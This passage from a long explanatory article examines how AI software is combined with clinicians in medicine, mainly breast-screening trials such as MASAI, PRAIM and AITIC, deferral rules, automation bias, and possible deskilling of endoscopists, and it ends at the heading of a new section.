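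In GEMINI, the software served as a safety net after two radiologists had finished with a mammogram. It flagged 1,345 women whom they had not recalled. Reviewers looked again, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 of these women. Eleven had cancers that the ordinary routine had not detected, and four of those cancers had already been through arbitration. However, the reviewers dismissed more than 100 flags for each cancer they found.

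Software that sorts scans can change the order in which radiologists read them as well as the number of readers. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that one hospital cut the median time to detection of brain haemorrhages from 512 minutes to 19 by deploying software that moves suspected cases up the list. A radiologist still reads every scan, but a scan with a haemorrhage that the software misses keeps its usual place in the queue, and that delay can be dangerous.

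### How deferral works

Deferral combines a classifier, which proposes an answer for each case, with a rule that either lets the answer stand or hands the case to a person. Computer scientists call this rule a rejector. In the simplest version, each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and each referral to a person carries a fixed penalty *c*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, note that the classifier's answer should then stand only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for a referral is a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake, the threshold is 95%.

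Medicine needs a more elaborate rule, because some mistakes are worse than others and the person can be wrong too. Suppose a screening programme counts a radiologist's reading as a cost of 1 and a missed cancer as a cost of 500, and that a radiologist finds 80% of cancers. To keep the sum short, ignore false alarms. The calculation for each woman has three steps:

1. The classifier estimates her probability of cancer, *p*.
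2. The rule compares the two expected costs. Clearing her mammogram unread costs 500*p*. Having a radiologist read it costs 1 + 100*p*, because the radiologist would still miss one cancer in five.
3. The rule hands the case over if reading is cheaper, which happens when *p* is above 1/400, or 2.5 in 1,000.

With these invented costs, the software would clear Transpara's low-risk band, where ScreenPoint expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and defer the intermediate band, where it expects 4, to radiologists. The right rule depends on the staff available as well as on the software. If a shortage of radiologists doubled the cost of a reading, the cut-off would rise to 5 in 1,000, and the software would clear the intermediate band too. The same would happen if radiologists found only 40% of the cancers, because a reading would then be worth half as much.

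Developers can write such a rule by hand or train it. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "ask the expert" as one more category that the classifier can choose, so a single training procedure produces both the answers and the rule. Training requires data on how the expert did on past cases, so that the classifier can learn where the expert is strong. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that an expert may have information the classifier lacks, and so can beat even the best possible classifier. For example, a radiologist who can look up a woman's earlier mammograms may be worth consulting even when the software is fairly confident.

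With enough data, training with this method is mathematically guaranteed to approach the best possible combination of classifier and rule. This guarantee is less useful when the model is too simple for the task. In an example from *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), a training method with such a guarantee kept making errors when restricted to simple models, while a method without one eliminated them. A trained rule may also send radiologists more cases than they can read. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this by training the classifier and the rule separately and limiting how many cases each expert receives.

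There is less evidence from patients than theory. Health Imaging's *MIT's AI system diagnoses chest conditions on x-rays* reported that Mozannar and Sontag's system was 8% better at detecting an enlarged heart than either the software or the human reader alone, but the "experts" in those early tests were simulated. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective test on mammograms from a national screening programme, in which the software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, and the average radiologist had 87.2% and 93.4%. When the software decided the cases it was confident about and radiologists read the rest, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%. A retrospective test can't show how well radiologists would read if they spent the whole day on uncertain cases.

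### Sorting by risk in the MASAI trial

The best evidence on any of these designs comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of sorting by risk. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI system Transpara or to ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and reports interim results for roughly the first 80,000 women.

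In the software group, one radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The second radiologist could see the first's conclusion, as is normal in that region. Readers knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images once without the software's marks and once with them. Their instructions were to recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they could refer any doubtful case to a consensus meeting. If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram went to ordinary double reading.

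The saving in work follows from simple arithmetic. At the interim analysis the software group had 39,996 women:

| Score | Women | Readings each | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 1 | 36,815 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 5,750 |
| No score | 306 | 2 | 612 |
| Total | 39,996 | | 43,177 |

Reading all these mammograms twice would have taken 79,992 readings. Consensus meetings added about 3,200 readings in each group of the trial, bringing the totals to 46,345 with the software and 83,231 without it, a 44.3% reduction. Single reading can save at most half the work, because one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings, but assuming 50 an hour, they estimated that the software saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

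The main question was whether screening would miss cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

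MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers weighed interval cancers against workload and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the software passed. This is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish a decrease or show that the two methods are equal. A 20% increase would have been about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and a programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably refuse a margin that a short-staffed one would accept.

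The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from cancers found at screening. Sánchez gives the final detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% because screening found more cancers. An extra detection helps a woman only if the cancer would otherwise have harmed her. At the interim analysis, the software group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, against 38 in the control group. But Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, and the software group had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. Sánchez notes that the trial's endpoints did not include breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis.

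MASAI tested sorting, scores, marks and an instruction about the highest-risk women as a package. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that a second reader detects an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, so the package probably more than made up for the second reader's absence. The trial cannot show which part of the package was responsible. All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

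### When radiologists choose whether to use the software

The German PRAIM study was much larger and covered a wider range of clinics, but it was not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which followed 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

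Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could open it in the new viewer, which included the software, or in the clinic's usual one. An examination counted as part of the software group if at least one of them used the new viewer. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer, and some read the tagged examinations in the new viewer and then switched to the usual one for the rest. They switched because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom that enlarges all four images together, and because notes made in it did not display properly at consensus meetings if colleagues had used the usual viewer.

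This habit gave the comparison group more than its share of women with cancer. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 women get the "normal" tag. All 60 cancers are among the other 4,000, and radiologists find them all with or without the software. If they use the software for 5,000 tagged examinations and 1,000 untagged ones, the software group has 15 cancers among 6,000 women, or 2.5 per 1,000. The comparison group has 45 among 4,000, or 11.3 per 1,000. The software appears to reduce cancer detection, although it has no effect in this example.

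Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each examination by the chance that a similar one would have gone to the other group. In the invented example, a quarter of the untagged examinations went to the software group, so each untagged examination counts as three-quarters in that group and one-quarter in the comparison group. Each tagged examination counts as one-sixth in the software group and five-sixths in the comparison group. Both groups then have 7.1 cancers per 1,000, which correctly shows no effect.

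In the real study, the detection rate before weighting was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it. After weighting, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a gain of 17.6% with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with the software, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it.

Weighting can remove only the differences that researchers have measured, here the pair of radiologists and the software's tag. If radiologists also switched viewers when an untagged image looked difficult, some bias would remain. To check for this, Eisemann and colleagues analysed a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%. Ciurescu and colleagues are more sceptical of this kind of study. They found a pooled gain in detection of 22% in five non-randomised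 studies and 13% in three randomised or paired trials, and say that confounding would produce that pattern. But the estimate from the three trials was very imprecise, and MASAI alone showed a gain of 29%, so PRAIM's result is not implausibly large.

PRAIM also shows how much a safety net's results depend on its threshold. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 women proved to have cancer, about one for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 122 in GEMINI. Vara's safety net was set to trigger on only 1.5% of examinations, while GEMINI's software flagged more than 12% for extra review. The comparison somewhat favors PRAIM, because its alerts appeared after a single radiologist's verdict, and the other radiologist might have found some of the same cancers.

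### The case for separate roles

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists and software worked on the same images. In a *Radiology* editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue that radiologists and software should usually do different jobs. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In the editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, he and Topol propose giving each side "complementary yet separate responsibilities", so that radiologists have fewer occasions to ignore the software's good advice or follow its bad advice.

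Their concern rests partly on an experiment by Rajpurkar's team, summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026). In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. A model ranked the cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The team concluded that the radiologists had given the model too little weight.

Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to divide the work. The software can go first, for example by summarising the patient's record before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first, and the software then writes the report and suggests follow-up. Or a department can assign some cases to the software, some to a radiologist and some to both. Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix these approaches. A trauma centre might let the software go first on overnight chest X-rays but have the doctor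 go first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar has also proposed a form of deferral in which the software reads the cases where it has high confidence and clinicians read the rest, seeing the software's output only when they are unsure.

Lång and colleagues designed the MASAI trial on nearly the opposite principle. They showed readers the scores in order to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Knowing that a mammogram is in the top tenth should make a radiologist look harder, and knowing that it is low-risk should reduce false alarms. The trial's good results are evidence against any general claim that shared work fails, but they do not show that sharing is better than separation, because no group read with the scores hidden.

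*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial outside imaging, also favours sharing the work. Clinicians averaged 85% on diagnostic test cases when they saw an AI system's opinion before forming their own, 82% when they gave their own opinion first and then saw the system's, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The first two groups did not differ significantly overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This gives some reason to doubt the common advice that doctors should always form their own opinion first. However, the AI system alone scored 87%, so there was no sign that the clinicians improved on it, and the trial did not measure effects on patients.

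Giving the software and the clinician separate tasks still leaves a hand-off between them. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes software that drafts a chest X-ray report in about three seconds. A radiologist then pastes the draft into the hospital's system and edits it, which requires deciding how far to trust it. Only cases that the software handles from start to finish avoid this problem.

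### Clearing normal cases without a radiologist

The fullest form of separation is automatic clearance, in which the algorithm clears some examinations without a radiologist reading them. In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the images of each of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination without software. In the other, the Transpara software classified examinations it scored from 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software cleared 19,917 examinations and left 11,384 for double reading. This reduced the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. Having one radiologist read every examination would have reduced it by 50%.

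The software strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. But the software strategy also recalled more women (5.5%, compared with 4.8%) and failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recall. Clearing an examination can neither find a cancer nor cause a recall, so both increases must come from the help radiologists had with the remaining cases. Clearing examinations caused the software strategy to miss 11 cancers that standard reading found. Finding those 11 took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer.

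Radiologists also read those 11 women's images under the standard strategy, so their cancers were found. This made the trial safe, but it also means nobody knows how many of the 11 would have returned with an interval cancer, or how advanced it would have been. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build up a layered image of the breast, so a cut-off may need separate testing for each type of image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of tomosynthesis. If radiologists in that study had read only the high-risk examinations, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

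PRAIM provides another argument in favour. Radiologists in the software group recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had a "normal" tag, and only 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. Removing the 57% of examinations with a tag would save only roughly 43% of reading time, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others.

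The case for autonomous reporting is stronger where patients would otherwise wait a long time. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. It proposes that software report the normal ones and that clinicians be able to ask for a radiologist's review. But chest X-rays vary more than screening mammograms. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share that show disease. Software that wrongly cleared 2% of abnormal X-rays would miss 2 patients in every 10,000 if 1% of the X-rays showed disease, and 40 if 20% did.

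In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, cited by Sánchez, an autonomous eye-screening system had a sensitivity of 87.2%. Its misses are easier to accept because patients are tested every year, whereas women in the UK breast screening programme wait three years between screenings.

Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports using software as a second reader and for sorting, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. One of their reasons is that accuracy varies widely. The average AUC across 14 studies was 0.890, but they calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.731 to 0.960. A cut-off that is safe in Córdoba may therefore be unsafe elsewhere, or in Córdoba itself after a change of scanner. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Córdoba researchers want further study of the legal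 and safety questions that unread examinations raise.

The most serious objection to letting an algorithm clear examinations is that clinicians no longer do the readings that would reveal its mistakes. A random check of cleared examinations would find few cancers, since 2,000 of them would contain about one at the rate in AITIC. Checking that many would reveal a major failure but could easily miss a doubling of the error rate.

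## Whether clinicians catch an algorithm's mistakes

Keeping a clinician in charge protects patients from an algorithm's mistakes only if the clinician notices them. A clinician may accept a wrong output, dismiss a right one, or gradually lose the skill to tell them apart. Trying to prevent one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a radiologist who learns to distrust the software will accept fewer of its errors but may also ignore more of the cancers it finds.

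### Accepting a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, or to miss what it did not flag. Researchers can measure it by deliberately showing clinicians wrong output. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram was a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

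| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still got fewer than half right. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time, but they might be even less prepared for the mistakes of one that was rarely wrong. The two columns also cover different mammograms, so some of the gap could exist because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder.

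A newer experiment avoids that problem by having people read the same mammograms twice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial product, which had missed the cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also fixed their gaze less often and for less time when the software had missed the cancer. These differences were only a few percent, so the readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

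False marks did less harm. On 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on their own, but only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three marks. The marks' low suspicion scores (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured the readers. Chen's team recommends that manufacturers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But extra marks also slow reading. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. The study was a pilot, and two-thirds of its mammograms showed cancer, so its rates would not apply to ordinary screening.

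Experience may protect clinicians better when the output is easy to check. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. This is weak evidence because each group had only three readers. One plausible reason for the difference from the mammography result is that a mark on an artery shows an expert exactly where to look, whereas a suggested BI-RADS grade sums up the whole examination without giving a reason. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review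 of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias increases when output is harder to verify.

### Dismissing a right output

The best evidence on dismissal comes from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the case of every woman flagged by either radiologist or by the software was discussed at a consensus meeting. In 2025, Karin Dembrower and colleagues analysed the meeting's decisions for 54,991 women. The figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

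| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 3.4% |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 22% |
| Both radiologists but not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the software | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% |

Women flagged only by the software were recalled at the meeting about a third as often as women flagged by a single radiologist. Among the women recalled, however, those flagged only by the software were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Agreement between two radiologists strongly influenced decisions at the meeting, but only 9 of the 360 women recalled on that basis had cancer.

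These figures suggest, but don't prove, that the radiologists undervalued the software. If a meeting recalls only the most obvious of the software's cases, it will find cancer in many of them, even if there is little among the rest. To recall software-flagged women at the single-radiologist rate of 14.2%, the meeting would have needed to recall about 180 more, and the analysis does not show how many of them had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the software may flag signs that radiologists find less obvious, in which case distrust would not be the explanation. They planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

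The British study of 45,602 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, provides this kind of follow-up. It tracked cancers for 39 months, and 22 readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration. The pairs overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. Other readers had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening. Another 28 appeared before the next screening round, and the remaining 52 were found at that round.

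Some of these decisions were more reasonable than the total suggests. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the software had correctly flagged the woman but pointed to the wrong place, so a reader who examined the marked area would have found nothing there. In another 24, the software had marked only the cancer, so those dismissals are harder to defend.

Arbitration also removed many false alarms. If a recall by either the first human reader or the software counted, specificity was 88.2% before arbitration. Arbitration raised it to 96.8% but lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. The arbitrators prevented about 3,900 false recalls and missed about 117 cancers that had been flagged, or 33 false recalls prevented for each cancer missed. Some programmes would accept this trade-off, particularly as many of the missed cancers did not cause symptoms before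 the next round. But the software's main advantage was in finding cancers early, and arbitration removed most of it. Before arbitration, the software and the first reader together flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, about twice the share that two human readers flagged. After arbitration, the share was 8.8% for the software and first reader and 5.9% for two human readers.

Neither study can separate distrust of the software from the difficulty of its cases. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, came closer by randomly varying whether a radiologist or an AI system read first and whether the second reader knew which. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader's marks always appeared in the same format, and the second reader knew their source half the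 time. When the AI system read first, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases if they knew this and in 13.6% if they did not.

Knowing the source therefore made them more critical, but it does not seem to have made them dismiss more cancers. They wrongly rejected 13 cancers that the software had found, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not, and none that a radiologist had found. Because they rejected about as many when the source was hidden, the appearance of the lesions or the marks explains the rejections better than prejudice against AI does. Most of the rejected cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

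### Losing the skill to check

A clinician who uses software every day may become worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing its mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes suspicious growths. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks these growths on live video. In a trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

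The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. It covered 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the software arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination made little difference, and the rate fell at all four centres.

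The fall has several other possible explanations, most of which Budzyń and colleagues raise. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with the software. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, and the records lacked the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, would also produce this pattern.

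The results with the software on add to the doubt, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. If they had only come to depend on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before it was introduced. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain both falls. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that in randomised trials of such software, part of the apparent benefit may come from doctors doing worse than usual in the comparison group. Whatever the cause, doctors found on average about as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, per examination as before.

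A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

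| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 1.03 for the inexperienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). These intervals rule out a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, but they don't rule out a smaller fall.

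The trial did not directly replicate the Polish study. It used a different product, measured a different outcome, and tested the doctors after the software had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors could lose skill while using the software and regain it afterwards. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some did few examinations in the last phase. It is therefore plausible that clinicians who use AI lose skill, but neither study establishes this. A hospital has most reason to worry if staff must take over when the software fails, because they would be working without it immediately after heavy use.

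### When review improves on the algorithm

Whether a clinician's review helps depends on which answers the clinician changes. Suppose an algorithm answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. The table shows four invented reviewers who can reverse its answers:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90.0% |
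| Reverses one answer in ten at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 82.0% |
| Makes mostly the same mistakes as the algorithm | 5 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 88.7% |
| Makes mostly different mistakes | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 94.2% |

The random reviewer does harm because the algorithm is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so random reversals change more right answers than wrong ones. The last two reviewers reverse equally few right answers, but one can recognize the algorithm's errors, while the other is misled by the same images that the algorithm misclassifies.

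Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses. Review improves accuracy when (1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *d*, which is the same as *c*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reverse a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. A reviewer who improves the accuracy of an early version of a product can therefore reduce the accuracy of a better version, even if *c* and *d* stay the same.

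The results from Sossavi and colleagues show how this works with real readers. The first reader, whether human or software, was right in 1,314 of the 1,760 double readings and wrong in 446. The second readers corrected 213 of the errors (48%) and changed 68 of the right answers to wrong ones (5%), which raised accuracy from 74.7% to 82.9%. They were about nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. If they had behaved the same way with a first reader who was right more than about 90% of the time, they would have lowered accuracy, though they might have intervened less if they had known the first reader was that good. The calculation also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, although few patients would see them that way.

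In the same experiment, a radiologist and the software together were less accurate than radiologists alone. The five radiologists who read first had an average accuracy of 84.5% on their own, and the software's accuracy was 74.0%. When the software read first and a radiologist reviewed its marks, accuracy was 80.8%. The reviewing radiologists rejected some of the software's false alarms but accepted too many. The researchers had set the software's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and a higher threshold might have changed the result.

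A language model often outperforms the clinician using it, and the pair then does worse than the model alone because the clinician doesn't use its good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In the more recent *From Tool to Teammate* trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own came within 2 percentage points of the AI alone. So how clinicians use a model can matter a great deal. But these were prepared written cases, which give a model an advantage it would not have in a consultation where the patient leaves something out.

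Radiologists and mammography software often miss different cancers. A Dutch-led study by van Winkel and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), found that AI missed some cancers that radiologists recalled but detected a similar number that the radiologists missed. Using both could therefore catch more cancers than using either alone, but it also raised more false alarms. Specificity was 95.8% with AI added, compared with 97.7% for a single radiologist and 97.8% for the software alone.

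Differences in errors help only if the radiologist acts on them. AuntMinnie reports a 2026 study by Ambinder and colleagues in a US setting where one radiologist reads each mammogram. They compared 24,520 women screened after the introduction of Transpara with 21,630 screened before, and found no significant difference in recall or cancer detection. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so the study is weaker evidence than the randomised MASAI trial, which found a gain in detection. But it does show that a hospital cannot assume that installing the product will produce that gain.

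### Remedies for poor checking

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians form an opinion before they see the algorithm's. Of the remedies discussed here, only this one has any evidence from patients' outcomes, and that evidence is indirect. In MASAI, radiologists read the highest-scoring mammograms first without the software's marks and then with them, and Gommers and colleagues found no large increase in interval cancers. But no group saw the marks straight away, so the trial did not test whether the order mattered. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant overall difference between clinicians who gave their own opinion first and those who saw the AI's first.

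Reading an image before seeing the software's output does not stop clinicians deferring to it afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists to reassess mammograms after seeing AI output and to explain any changes. When they changed a grade, they sometimes said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. Reading first does keep the initial opinion on record, so a department can count how often clinicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing the software's output. It offers less protection against clinicians dismissing what the software flags. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD formed their opinions without seeing the software's output, and the consensus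 meeting still gave its flags little weight.

Displaying the algorithm's uncertainty should help clinicians decide which outputs to examine closely. Sossavi and colleagues recommend showing confidence scores, but did not test them. Scores shown only with marks cannot warn clinicians about a cancer the algorithm leaves unmarked. The product in Chen's experiment marked only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a cancer that scored 4 went unmarked. A score for the whole examination would partly solve this problem, but an algorithm can also give a wrong output a high confidence score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of the output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. There is better evidence for telling readers that the marks came from software, which raised the correction rate in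 a randomised comparison, though on test cases rather than in practice.

A department could also plant test cases in the daily work, using old examinations with known answers and pairing some with deliberately wrong output. It would reveal the test cases before anyone acted on the result. It could then estimate how often each reader corrects a wrong answer and how often they reverse a right one. The experiments by Dratsch's and Chen's teams show that planted errors can be used to measure automation bias, but neither team tested whether planting them makes readers more careful. A few planted errors also can't give a precise rate for one person. If a radiologist catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Pooling the results would give a useful figure for the department, but the test cases would add reading time.

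The Polish study gives little support to the idea that regular practice without AI preserves doctors' skill. Its endoscopists did nearly half of their later examinations (648 of 1,382) without the software, and detection in those examinations still fell. If the software caused the fall, working without it on alternate days was not enough to prevent it, and if something else did, the study gives no reason to require such practice. To find out whether the practice helps, a trial would have to assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in a random order.

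Some evidence supports changing how clinicians are trained, but most of it compares people who already differed in experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 trainee radiologists assessed written breast cases with right and wrong AI estimates. Wrong estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, but hardly affected trainees who had completed a period of specialist breast imaging. This supports teaching people to read images before they rely on software, although the trainees with specialist experience were also further along in their training generally.

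Brief attempts to change attitudes look less promising. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) gave four groups of radiologists different messages about AI before they read mammograms and found no significant difference in their errors. Radiologists with more experience of such software did not make fewer errors either. Teaching people how a particular model fails may help more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors are trained to use AI, but its own simulated consultations still showed signs of over-reliance.

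## How clinicians set the answers an algorithm learns from

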